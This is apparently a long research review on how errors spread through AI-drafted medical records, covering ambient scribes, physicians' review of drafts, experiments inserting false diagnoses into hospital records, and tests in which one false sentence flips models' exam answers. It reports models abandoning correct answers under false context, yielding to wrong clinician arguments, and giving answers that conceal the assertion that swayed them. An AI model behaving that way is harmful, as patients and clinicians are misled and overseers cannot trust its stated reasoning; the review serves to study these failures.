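A scribe can also accurately record something that was already wrong. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, using five scripted consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient. Medical students played all the parts, and the student playing the interpreter made 20 deliberate errors. Two commercial scribes then wrote notes from the recordings.

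One AI scribe copied 11 of the interpreter's 20 errors (55%) into its note, and the other scribe copied 12 (60%). Both used the interpreter's words as their source text, so when a patient said his throat itched and the interpreter said it burned, both notes recorded burning.

The scribes had the original Spanish on the recording and sometimes used it. When a parent said that a child coughed at night and wheezed, the interpreter left out the wheezing, but one scribe recorded it anyway. A doctor who spoke no Spanish would have had only the interpreter's version to write down, and so would have repeated all ten of the interpreter's errors in patients' statements. One scribe also repeated all ten, but the other repeated eight, which is slightly better than even a careful doctor without Spanish could have done.

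Of the ten interpreter errors in clinicians' statements, one scribe carried over only three and the other only two. In one scenario, the clinician told the patient to take two Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter said every four. Both notes recorded six hours, so the study counted this as an error that did not spread. The notes recorded the clinician's instruction accurately, but nobody who read them later would know that the patient had heard a different one.

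In another scenario, the clinician asked about bright red blood and about black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding. The interpreter asked only about the bright red blood, and the patient answered no. Both notes recorded that the patient denied black stools as well. Rabotin and colleagues counted this as a carried error. If they had classed it and one similar case as new errors by the scribe, the totals would have been 9 and 11.

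These rates are rough because the study used 20 scripted errors and tested products in August 2025. But the study identifies a kind of error that the signing clinician usually cannot catch. For example, the clinician asked about black stools, heard the interpreter translate the answer as "no", and would find the same answer in the note.

### How many errors clinicians catch

Review works only if clinicians read the drafts and are good at spotting mistakes. Raka and colleagues conclude that the published evidence on AI scribes does not establish that they do either. Studies of scribes in use have mostly measured time, workload and burnout. The Fox audit examined only the drafts and did not measure what a clinician would have caught.

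PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the closest experiment, a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues that used AI-drafted replies to patients' messages instead of visit notes. Twenty primary care physicians near Baltimore and Washington read 18 patient messages, each with a drafted reply, and edited the replies as if to send them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

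For each of the four faulty drafts, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error. On average, a physician missed the errors in two thirds of these drafts, and only one physician addressed all four. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

This was a simulation, so the physicians may have paid less attention than they would with real patients. All the drafts came from AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the same physicians would have checked a colleague's draft more carefully. The catch rate could be higher or lower for visit notes. A doctor who has just seen the patient remembers the conversation, which should help, but a visit note usually covers more facts than a reply to one message, so there is more to check.

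The share of faulty drafts that reviewers catch greatly affects how many errors enter the record. Suppose that 31% of drafts contain an error and a doctor has 20 visits a day. If reviewers miss two thirds of the faulty drafts, as in the message experiment, about one signed note in five will still be faulty, or about four a day. If doctors who were present at the visit catch nine in ten, about one signed note in 32 will be faulty, or about three a week. No study yet shows which case is closer to practice.

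Editing records give a little indirect evidence of how carefully physicians review drafts. In the Davis pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of the drafts unchanged. They may have read some of those unchanged drafts and found nothing to fix, since they had no quality concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. The differences between physicians are stronger evidence. One changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. Specialty and personal style explain some of that range, but the physicians probably also differed in how carefully they read.

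### Why a signature lets errors through

Writing a note forces a clinician to recall what happened and decide what matters, while reading a finished one does not. Raka and colleagues argue that a fluent draft invites quick, intuitive acceptance instead of slow, effortful thinking. Poor grammar or a garbled sentence would prompt a second look, but language models rarely produce either, even when the content is wrong. An invented calendar date can even look like careful documentation. Fox and colleagues expect such errors to be among the easiest to miss, though they did not test this.

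People also tend to check automated output less than they should, which is called automation bias, and a tool that is usually right encourages this. In *Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated* (Cockburn, 2026), Elizabeth Deveny, who heads the Consumers Health Forum of Australia, says that users check carefully for the first few weeks and then stop because they assume the text will be right. She refers to evidence for this but doesn't name a study. Sean Stevens, a family doctor in Perth who advises a scribe company, told Cockburn that three years ago he had to correct several things in every transcription, and that he now makes one correction in every third or fourth.

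If his experience is typical, the scribes have improved a great deal, but the remaining errors may be harder to catch. A doctor who has just read three clean drafts has less reason to check the fourth closely than one who finds a mistake in every draft. Better scribes could still leave fewer errors in signed notes, as long as review does not decline faster than the drafts improve.

Time pressure also discourages careful reading. Raka and colleagues cite a study of 8,581 clinicians in which those who adopted scribes saved an average of 13 minutes in the record per eight scheduled hours. Resident physicians saved 94 minutes. Clinicians would use up some of that time if they compared each line with their memory of the visit, and a hospital that bought the scribe to see more patients may already have filled the time with appointments.

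AI-drafted messages raise a similar problem. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The AI drafts were often too long and contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, and correcting them frequently took more work than the drafts saved. A busy physician can avoid that work by sending the draft unedited.

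Residents gain the most time from AI scribes but have the least experience judging notes. They may recognise a wrong dose but not notice that the note has missed the point of the visit. In May 2026, Raka and colleagues looked at public information from 25 leading US medical schools and found no curriculum that explicitly addressed AI scribes.

Even careful readers have particular trouble with omissions, because the clinician has to remember the missing fact without a prompt, which is harder in a busy clinic. In the Fox audit, one product repeatedly left out the diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient. One note gave all the advice for gastroenteritis without naming the illness. The clinician who signs such a note knows what the advice was for and may fill in the diagnosis mentally without noticing the gap, but a doctor who reads the note six months later cannot. Automated checkers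 also detect added content much better than missing content.

### Errors that patients found

Patients have caught some of the errors that got past review. They know whether they take a drug or have had a disease, so they can notice false entries about either, but they are less likely to know what a test result should have been.

The woman whose "null demyelination" result became demyelination was a healthcare professional, and she queried the result and the hospital corrected it. Someone without her training might have believed the summary. She told Healthwatch that it was "very traumatising" to receive a false diagnosis and then hear that it was "a typo". Healthwatch also heard from a patient with a communication disability who read AI-generated notes in the NHS app and did not recognise what they had meant to say. Others had better experiences, and one said a clinic letter was more accurate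 than earlier ones.

The Next Web reports that the Healthwatch cases also include a scribe that replaced a prescribed drug with one of a similar name. The Fox audit found the same kind of mistake under controlled conditions, where Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, became cetirizine, an allergy tablet.

In Australia, Rebecca Green agreed to let her urologist use AI to transcribe an appointment. After surgery for kidney stones in March 2026, she read the letter the urologist had sent to her family doctor. According to Cockburn's report, the letter said she took small doses of psychedelic mushrooms and that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidneys. Green says she has never taken them. She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury at the time and feared that a mention of illegal drugs could harm her case.

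The urologist apologised and corrected the letter, but could not establish how the claim had got there. She thought it came from an error in the "dictation or transcription process", so the scribe may have invented the claim, misheard something or had no part in it. The false statement had already become part of the medical reasoning. A family doctor who accepted the mushrooms as the cause of the bleeding would have had less reason to look for another one.

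The same article cites cases collected by the campaign group Digital Rights Watch, in which a scribe recorded breast cancer in the wrong breast and epilepsy in a patient who did not have it. Deveny says patients often discover errors by chance and then struggle to trace them and get them changed.

All these cases became public because somebody noticed the error, so we cannot use them to estimate how many errors go unnoticed. To get an error corrected, patients have to see the text, understand it and feel able to challenge a doctor. Many may not know there is an AI-written note to check. In Healthwatch's poll, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year said they were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of those appointments presumably involved no scribe, but in others nobody may have told the patient.

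### Measuring safety after signing

Sorin and Klang (2026) argue in *AI Scribe Safety* that researchers stop measuring too early. Most evaluations cover the draft, but other people and programs use a note only after the clinician signs it. Billing codes, disease registries, later notes and AI tools may all draw on it. If a note omits the patient's shortness of breath, the next clinician may not know that the symptom came up.

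Sorin and Klang propose that studies follow individual errors from the visit through the draft and the signed note to every later document that draws on that note. At each step, researchers would check whether the information was still complete and correct, whether anyone had fixed the error and whether it had affected care.

Their article is a short commentary without new data, but the proposal addresses a weakness in the research. A count of errors in drafts overstates the danger if clinicians correct most of them, and understates it if one uncorrected error spreads to ten documents. Two scribes with the same error rate could also differ greatly in safety, depending on which errors they make. An irrelevant remark about a patient's computer skills will probably do no harm however often other documents repeat it, but a falsely recorded aspirin allergy could influence every later emergency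 visit.

Such a study would be harder to run than an audit of drafts. Researchers would need to keep the recording of the visit, because a signed note doesn't show what was left out of it. They would also need to recognise the error after other authors had reworded it, and to wait months or years for some of the consequences. They could test one part much more easily by putting a known error into a record, giving the record to a language model and checking whether the error appears in what the model writes.

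## What does a model do with errors it finds in a record?

In 2026, Liu and colleagues inserted AI-written text into hospital records written before language models existed, then compared the summaries that other models wrote from different versions of the same record. One experiment inserted ordinary AI summaries with no deliberate error. The other inserted a possible diagnosis that the patient's record did not support.

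### Seven models and 300 hospital stays

The records came from MIMIC-III, a research database of critical-care patients, and covered 300 hospital stays, each by a different patient. Each patient's main illness was an infection, a circulatory disease or a lung disease. Each record contained at least three hedged findings, such as a condition that a doctor considered possible but had not confirmed.

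The models that summarised these records (the readers) had to write the discharge summary's account of the hospital stay. Their instructions were to use only the notes, add no diagnoses, and keep every finding as certain or uncertain as it was in the notes. Liu and colleagues could then compare each account with the one written by the patient's own doctor.

The main model used to read the records was Google's Gemma-4-26B, and six other models repeated at least part of the work. All seven are mid-sized models that anyone can download, and the researchers ran them on their own machines to comply with the database's terms of use. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B wrote most of the inserted text and scored most of the results.

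Each comparison used two versions of the same patient's record that differed only in the inserted text. Some hospital stays are much harder to summarise than others, and pairing the records keeps that difference from distorting the result.

### What AI summaries do to the next summary

The first experiment tested note bloat, the build-up of redundant text in a record. Qwen wrote summaries of about 200 words, each covering the original notes up to that point. Liu and colleagues inserted these between the existing notes until they made up a chosen share of the record, from 5% to 50%. A 6,000-word record would need 2,000 added words, or about ten summaries, to reach 25%. Other versions of the record had the same amount of text added in the same places, but used either passages copied from the patient's earlier notes or standard phrases with no information about the patient.

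One of the measures was ROUGE-L, which scores how closely a text matches a reference, in this case the doctor's account. It finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in the two texts. Suppose a doctor wrote "patient started on heparin for embolism" and a model wrote "patient was given heparin for an embolism". The shared sequence is "patient heparin for embolism", so the score is 8 divided by 13, or about 62 out of 100. If the model had written "was not given", reversing the meaning, the score would fall only to about 57.

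Records that were 25% AI summaries led to ROUGE-L scores 0.66 to 1.13 points lower than records with the same amount of copied text. All seven reader models showed the loss. For the main reader, it grew from 0.35 points at a share of 10% to 0.93 points at 50%. These differences are about half as large as the variation between runs of the same model, and nobody comparing two summaries would notice them.

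Summaries can score lower without containing more errors. When AI text made up a quarter of the record, the main reader's summaries each contained about four more claims than with copied text, and the share of claims supported by the doctor's account was 3.7 percentage points lower. The share that contradicted the doctor's account hardly changed, so most of the extra claims were things the doctor had left out, which may have been true but unimportant. The scoring model rated accuracy clearly lower than with copied text only when AI summaries made up half of the record, where the difference was 0.37 points on a five-point scale.

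To test whether the loss came from the style of the AI summaries or their content, Liu and colleagues had Qwen reword the copied passages without changing the findings or their certainty. The main reader scored almost the same with the reworded passages as with the originals (0.07 points lower at a share of 25%, and no different at 50%). With AI summaries, it scored 0.59 and 0.92 points lower, respectively, than with the reworded passages. The loss therefore came from the summaries' content rather than their style. Qwen also lost about as much when it read its own summaries as Gemma did, so a model does not seem to be affected differently by its own writing.

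It is less clear which content caused the damage. One plausible explanation is that copied passages repeat parts of old notes, while each AI summary restates the whole case with supporting detail. A model that finds the same laboratory value in five summaries may include it because the repetition makes it look important. Methods for shortening notes are designed to remove such repetition before a model reads the record. Mistakes in the AI summaries could also have contributed.

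### A diagnosis that nobody made

The second experiment tested diagnostic overcall, in which an AI tool records a possible diagnosis that the evidence does not support and a clinician would have left out. Liu and colleagues treat this as a distortion because the tool records only that nobody has ruled out the disease, not that the patient has it.

For each patient, they chose a disease that an automatic search could not find in the record. Some were related to the patient's main illness, meaning at least twice as common among patients with that illness as in the database overall. Others were unrelated, meaning less than half as common. Qwen first reworded one paragraph of a doctor's or nurse's note to produce the control version, then added the disease to that paragraph as a possibility, leaving the rest of the record unchanged.

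The formula for how often the disease spread is:

$$\pi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i^{+}\,(1 - m_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients. The value $m_i^{+}$ is 1 if the summary of patient $i$'s altered record mentions the added disease, as either possible or confirmed, and 0 otherwise. The value $m_i$ is defined the same way for the summary of the control record. The product $m_i^{+}(1 - m_i)$ is 1 only when the disease appears in the first summary but not the second, so $\pi$ is a carry rate that excludes diseases the model would have mentioned anyway. If 50 of 200 altered records led to a mention, and the control records of four of those patients did too, $\pi$ would be 46 out of 200, or 23%.

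The main reader included 24.6% of the related diseases and 16.1% of the unrelated ones in the summary, a difference that could be due to chance. For the five other readers in this experiment, the rates were 5.8% to 31.2% for related diseases and 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. The diseases nearly always remained possibilities, and no model turned them into confirmed diagnoses in more than 0.6% of cases.

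In one respect, the models that repeated the false possibility were following their instructions, which told them to hedge what the notes hedged. This may explain why the two readers with the highest accuracy ratings on unaltered records also carried over the most insertions, while the reader with the lowest rating carried over the fewest. A thorough summary includes more of the notes, including the false entries.

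A disease missing from the summary does not show that the model recognised the error. A summary leaves out most of the record, and a doubtful remark in a single note is an obvious thing to drop. The study does not report how often the readers carried over genuine possibilities, so we cannot tell whether they dropped false ones more often. The length of the insertion may have mattered more. Insertions written by another model, Nemotron, were typically five or six words long, compared with 16 for Qwen's, and the main reader carried over only 10.2% of the related diseases and 8.3% of the unrelated ones. Insertions of similar length spread at similar rates, whichever model wrote them.

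Standard quality scores did not reveal the added diseases. Liu and colleagues made 70 comparisons between summaries of altered and control records, covering text similarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Only two showed a statistically detectable change, fewer than the three or four expected by chance. Each score measures a whole summary, so one added phrase barely affects it, just as the word "not" barely affects ROUGE-L. A hospital that monitored its summarising tool with averages of these scores could see steady results while false possibilities passed from records into summaries.

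### What a clinician made of the insertions

A clinician on the team checked 24 pairs of summaries against the full records, without knowing which summary came from the altered version. In 22 pairs, the clinician and the scoring model agreed on whether the inserted disease had spread. But the clinician judged only 14 of the 24 insertions genuine errors, and considered most of the other ten reasonable possibilities for that patient. The automatic search looked for each disease's official name and a list of synonyms, so it could have missed diseases recorded in the notes under other names.

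This weakens the headline rates, because a good summary might well mention a reasonable possibility. But seven of the 14 genuine errors reached the summary, compared with three of the other ten, so there is no sign that genuine errors spread less. Neither figure estimates the usual rate, because the sample deliberately included many cases of spread. The clinician thought five of the seven genuine errors that reached the summary would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

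About 95% of the insertions used the disease's official title from the coding system, which is not how clinicians usually write, and a model might treat more natural phrasing differently. Each reader summarised a record only once, so the study did not test repeated rounds. Liu and colleagues did not use the strongest commercial models and want to see the test repeated with them.

Neither experiment removed anything from a record. Smith and Judeh (2026), in *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, illustrate the problem of missing information with an invented case. A woman who takes oral contraceptives develops a clot in the lung after a long flight, and a compressed note reduces this to "Pulmonary embolism. Started on anticoagulation". The oxygen readings, heart rate and scan remain elsewhere in the file, but the next clinician may see only the short version. A model could in principle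 reconstruct the case from the whole file, but not from the short note alone.

### One false sentence in a medical question

Tests with exam questions include stronger models and many more cases. For *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) collected 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions and had a model write false statements supporting the wrong answers. They tested seven models in 11 configurations, some of which differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering.

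On average, the models answered 71.1% of the original questions correctly. Adding one false statement reduced accuracy to 38.0%. Of the answers that had been right, 51.5% became wrong, mostly because the model switched to the exact answer the false statement supported. The models had answered the same questions correctly without the false statement, so a lack of medical knowledge cannot explain these failures.

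At their higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4 abandoned 36.1% of its right answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 39.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.0%, although Gemini had the best score on the original questions. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly but made Gemini worse. As with the most accurate readers in the hospital experiment, better performance on clean text did not bring better resistance to false text. The newest commercial models in the test date from February and March 2026, and these results may not hold for the stronger models released since.

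Some of the changed answers may have been defensible. A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed a sample of the questions and found that the original answer was still correct in 84.3% of them after the false statement was inserted. The panel also reviewed 89 responses from three strong configurations. Of these, 34 were wrong, drew on the false statement and could have caused serious harm, while only five gave the correct answer and rejected the false statement. The reviewed responses were wrong more often (84%) than those in the whole test (62%), so they may overstate the danger.

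### Whose statement the model is reading

How often the models abandoned a right answer depended on the apparent source of the false statement. They abandoned 18.5% of their right answers when the text presented the statement as the patient's own belief, 65.2% when it gave no source, and 69.5% when the statement seemed to come from an authority such as a guideline or a discharge note. False entries in medical records usually look like plain facts or a clinician's findings, the kinds of statement that misled the models most.

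An AI scribe can give a patient's words extra authority by presenting them as the clinician's own findings, as happened in notes in the Fox audit. If later models discount patients' reports but trust clinicians' findings, this change makes any error in what the patient said more likely to affect the models' answers.

Models may also follow a claim that comes with no reasons. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) used 8,627 of the same questions to compare false evidence for a wrong answer with a bare assertion that the wrong answer was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 21% of the time with the false evidence and 49% with the bare assertion. Two other models showed the same pattern.

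An entry such as "type 2 diabetes" on a problem list is also an assertion without reasons. Linzmayer and Elhadad draw this comparison, citing diagnostic errors that clinicians copy forward until the errors look like confirmed history. The comparison is imperfect because a sentence that names the right option in an exam question looks like an answer key, while a problem list gives the model one fact among many.

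Giving reasons for a false claim can make a model more or less likely to accept it, depending on the model. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) simulated clinicians who argued for a wrong diagnosis after a model had chosen the right one. GPT-5 gave in to 45.7% of the arguments with reasons and 16.5% of those without, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in to 42.9% and 73.9%, respectively. A hospital therefore could not assume that a safeguard designed around one model's weakness would suit another.

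People who see only the answer often cannot tell that a false statement influenced it. In a subset of 1,153 questions, GPT-5.4's visible answer did not mention the bare assertion 87% of the time, and 61% of those answers had adopted it. Two open models mentioned the false statement far more often in the reasoning text they produced before answering. When Linzmayer and Elhadad had another model look for influenced answers, it caught at most 78% of them from the reasoning text and at most 32% from the answers alone, with false alarms held to 5%. They had developed its instructions on the same data, so it would probably do less well on new cases. The companies behind the most capable models withhold the full reasoning text, so a clinician or program downstream usually has only the answer.

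### Wrong reasoning from a colleague

The effect can be smaller when a model has a full case to work from. Lopez and colleagues tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case came with the reasoning of a fictional clinician whose list of possible diagnoses omitted the correct one. On average, the share of runs in which a model's own list included the correct diagnosis fell by 5.4 percentage points. It fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, one of the older models, and hardly at all for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that can list several diagnoses can include a bad suggestion alongside the right one, which it can't do on a multiple-choice question that allows only one answer.

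The fictional clinician also recommended harmful next steps. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and counted a step as repeated if it appeared in at least one run. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9% of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, and GPT-4o repeated 77.8%.

Designers cannot solve this by making models ignore earlier clinicians, because a clinician's correct diagnosis can help the model. When the fictional clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models' lists included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average, though part of that gain was repetition. Models that resist bad arguments may also resist good ones. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, it gave up a correct diagnosis for a plausible wrong one at most 7.3% of the time, but it accepted a valid correction only about 27% of the time. A model that behaved this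 way with records would repeat fewer false diagnoses but might disregard a note that corrected one.

### Warnings and expressions of doubt

A general warning in the prompt helps somewhat. Zhou and colleagues tested three models on 600 questions and warned them that the added medical context might be false, outdated, irrelevant or misleading. The share of right answers that the models abandoned fell by 10.1 to 14.0 percentage points, but many failures remained.

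Lopez and colleagues had better results when their prompts expressed doubt about the clinician's reasoning. They added a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning", told the model that the clinician was inexperienced, or did both. Without these prompts, wrong reasoning lowered the share of runs in which GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Each prompt eliminated that drop, and GPT-5 still benefited from correct reasoning.

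Across the three models that received these prompts, the share of moderately harmful steps that appeared in most runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. The share of potentially fatal steps that appeared in at least one run fell less, from 29.6% to 23.5%.

In a medical record, the word "possibly" expresses the same kind of doubt. If a scribe drops it, the next model loses a signal that might have made it more careful. The hospital experiment is somewhat reassuring, because readers explicitly told to preserve hedges nearly always did. A hospital could also add hedges to doubtful entries, but only if somebody knew which entries were doubtful.

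### When models notice an error

Models can find errors in clinical text when asked to look for them. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, includes MEDEC, in which a model must decide whether each of 3,848 clinical texts contains an error, identify the sentence with the error and correct it. In examples from *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), models came close to expert reasoning when they corrected straightforward errors in diagnosis and treatment. They did less well when the right correction depended on context, as it often does in a long record.

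A model with a different task may notice an error and still do little about it. For *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians examined ten responses in which GPT-5 had addressed a false assumption in a patient's question. In three of them, the correction made up at most 5% of the response, and physicians found that the useful information around it often obscured it. For example, a model might warn a patient against a dangerous diet and then explain how to monitor the diet's success. A summary that questioned a diagnosis once and then listed treatment for it would create a similar problem for the next reader.

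Contradictory evidence in the context makes a false claim much less damaging. Zhou and colleagues also gave the models a true statement supporting the right answer and false statements supporting all the wrong ones. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as on the original questions, although the models still changed 18.7% of their right answers. A real record can be harder because copies of a single error, such as the misread "PE", all support the same wrong answer, while each false statement in the test supported a different one.

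When Zhou and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on especially difficult questions, web search reduced the share of right answers it abandoned from 81.5% to 16.1%. A smaller Gemini model still abandoned 40.7% with search. Search is useful for checking a general claim, such as the maximum dose of a drug, but no website can show whether a particular patient has diabetes.

Checking a claim about a patient requires primary evidence. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes RAD-LINTER, a model trained to compare X-ray reports with evidence from the image. It flagged 97.7% of 262 items in which the report and the evidence disagreed, and wrongly flagged 0.6% of 262 items in which they agreed. The developers balanced the test so that neither the report nor the evidence was enough on its own to identify a disagreement, and systems that received only one of them scored 50%,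 no better than guessing. A model that summarises notes without the scans, recordings or laboratory results is similarly limited when a false entry fits the rest of the record.

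## Do errors fade, persist or multiply over repeated rounds?

In the hospital experiment, each model summarised a record only once. A real record goes through many rounds, in which people and tools write new entries from old ones. A false entry could disappear within a few rounds or stay for decades, depending on how often new entries repeat it and whether anything contradicts it.

### A simple model

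Suppose that a tool writes each note from the previous one. On average it makes $n$ new errors per note and keeps a share $c$ of the errors it reads, which is the carry rate. If note $t$ contains $E_t$ errors on average, the next note contains

$$E_{t+1} = n + cE_t$$

The average stops changing once each note drops as many old errors as it adds new ones. Setting $E_{t+1}$ equal to $E_t$ gives the level at which errors settle:

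$$E^{*} = \frac{n}{1-c}$$

With 0.3 new errors per note and a carry rate of 0.25, errors settle at 0.4 per note and have nearly reached that level by the third note. With a carry rate of 0.9, they settle much more slowly, at 3.0 per note, ten times what each note adds. The tenth note has about 2.0 errors and the twentieth about 2.6. Errors grow without limit only if the tool never drops any.

These numbers are illustrations, because nobody has measured $n$ or $c$ over many rounds of a real record. They show that reducing copying helps most when the carry rate is high. Cutting the carry rate from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the final number of errors, the same gain a hospital would get from a scribe that makes half as many mistakes. Cutting it from 0.25 to 0.15 lowers the final number by only about 12%.

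An error can also spread to several documents at once, since a single clinic note may be used to write a referral letter, a discharge summary and the next AI summary. If $m$ later documents draw on each erroneous one, and each has a probability $c$ of repeating the error, then one error leads on average to $mc$ erroneous documents in the next round and $(mc)^k$ in round $k$. This number grows when $mc$ exceeds 1, just as an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person. If $c$ is 0.25, more than four documents must draw on each erroneous one for the error to multiply, but if $c$ is 0.9, two are enough.

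Individual errors can differ widely from the average. With five documents and a carry rate of 0.25, the average number of erroneous documents grows by a quarter each round, yet about 55% of errors eventually die out by chance. The growth comes from errors that survive the first few rounds. In practice, the number of documents a patient has limits this growth.

### The original error stays in the file

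A tool that reads only the latest note can lose an error for good. But old notes normally stay in the record, and a tool that reads the whole file encounters the original error every time. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the main model's summaries repeated 24.6% of the false possibilities related to the patient's illness. If five summaries each had an independent 24.6% chance of repeating such an entry, the chance that at least one would do so is

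$$1-(1-0.246)^5 \approx 0.76$$

The summaries would probably not be independent, because they draw on the same sentence and may come from the same model. If a model always repeated certain false entries and always left out the rest, five summaries would repeat the same false entries as one, and the figure would stay at 24.6%. The real figure is probably between 24.6% and the figure for independent summaries.

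Each summary that repeats the error also adds a copy to the file. If each mention had an independent 24.6% chance of being repeated, an error that appeared twice would have a 43% chance of appearing in the next summary. Nearly all the false diseases in the hospital experiment remained possibilities, but a model might start to treat them as established after several mentions.

### Why copies look like confirmation

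Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, shows how much harm double counting can do. Suppose that 1% of a group of patients have a disease, and that a patient's record is five times as likely to mention the disease if they have it as if they don't. Before reading the record, the odds that a patient has the disease are 1 to 99. One mention multiplies them by five, to 5 to 99, a probability of 4.8%.

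A reader who treats $k$ mentions as independent multiplies the odds by five each time:

$$\text{odds after } k \text{ mentions} = \frac{1}{99}\times 5^k$$

Three mentions then give a probability of 56%, and five give 97%. If the last four are copies of the first, they add no evidence, and the correct probability is still 4.8%.

Copies are some evidence that an entry is true if the people who made them also checked it. Suppose each author deletes a false entry a third of the time, roughly the share of errors that physicians caught in the experiment with drafted messages, and never deletes a true one. Each surviving copy then multiplies the odds that the entry is true by 1.5. One original and four copies give a probability of about 20%, well above 4.8% but far below 97%.

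In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested whether language models make this mistake, using news rather than medical material. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, showed them to four models as reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. Without reports, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table shows the share they accepted with reports.

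| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three reports in different words | Three reports in different words, with a note that they are rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% | 57% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% | 36% |

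The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, were clearly more likely to accept a claim when the report was copied. With Llama, 52 of the 80 claims went from rejected to accepted when three copies replaced one report, and none went the other way. Both models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report, so copies could hardly increase the number.

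Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, handled identical copies fairly well. Its acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be due to chance, and fell to zero once a note explained that the copies came from one source. But it accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings. When Metales and colleagues also allowed it to answer "unsure", it labelled 11% of the claims true after one report, 59% after three identical copies and 100% after three reworded ones.

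This matters for medical records because language models usually reword what they repeat. Three AI summaries that draw on one false diagnosis will look more like three separately written reports than three pasted paragraphs. Copies in a record also tend to appear under different clinicians' names. In the news experiment, Llama accepted none of the false claims when all three copies came from the same outlet, so its acceptance depended entirely on the copies appearing to come from different sources.

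Claims about invented people also resemble a patient's history more closely than well-known facts do, because a model doesn't know from training whether a particular patient once had a blood clot. When the false claims contradicted facts that the models could have learned in training, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 16% of them after three copies. For the invented people, the models accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rates, since they had little information besides the reports.

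The way a record divides text into notes may have a similar effect. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small models 160 words of evidence from a single document, either as one record or as four. Splitting the evidence into four records raised the probability the models gave to the answer it supported, relative to the opposite answer, by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging evidence from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. The effect persisted when both versions had the same layout and length, so extra headings and separators do not explain it. The study used general questions, but models could likewise give more weight to a patient's history when it is spread across four notes.

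*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that when sources conflicted in artificial tests, models normally chose the more credible source's information. Repeating the less credible source's information could reverse that choice. Instructions in the prompt did not sufficiently prevent this, but further training combined with a prompt about credibility helped. In a medical record, ten copies of a misread abbreviation could similarly outweigh one specialist's correction, though nobody has tested this with real notes.

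### Chains of rewriting

The simple model treats a repeated error as an exact copy. In practice, each round of rewriting can also damage statements that were true.

People do this too. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019) paid online workers to shorten the abstracts of 16 medical research papers. Each abstract began at about 2,000 characters. One worker cut it to 1,000, the next cut that summary to 500, and so on down to 64, with eight chains per abstract. Other workers summarised the original directly to each of these lengths. Both sets of summaries had the same length limits, so any difference between them came from the chain.

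The chains did worst on the most important information. They stated a paper's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries of the same length. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers died at higher rates, but that the relation reversed after the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. As the summaries got shorter, the qualification became harder to follow, and the last summary in one chain contradicted the paper.

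However, a good summary early in the chain could help. Workers who started from the best of the eight previous summaries preserved most kinds of facts at least as well as workers who read the original abstract. The exceptions were the conclusion and the main treatment or exposure under study. The best summaries probably helped because a clear, short text is easier to summarise than a long one full of jargon. These were research abstracts and the workers were not clinicians, so the rates do not carry over to patient records.

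In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran much longer chains with language models. They took passages of 100 to 200 words from news articles, book summaries and film scripts, and had a model translate each one into another language and back into English 100 times in a row. Another model split each version into separate claims and checked them against the original.

One article reported that a lorry driver had been fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000 because of a large rock. After 100 rounds, it was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock that ended in an explosion. The number 50,000 persisted, but its currency and nearly everything it referred to changed.

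Accuracy fell about five times as steeply when news articles were translated through Thai as through French. The worst results came from chains that passed through four other languages in each round and switched between models. After ten rounds, only 5.4% of the claims still matched the original. Ten rounds contain 50 translations, so if the loss was steady, each translation preserved about 94% of the claims, which would look acceptable in a test of just one.

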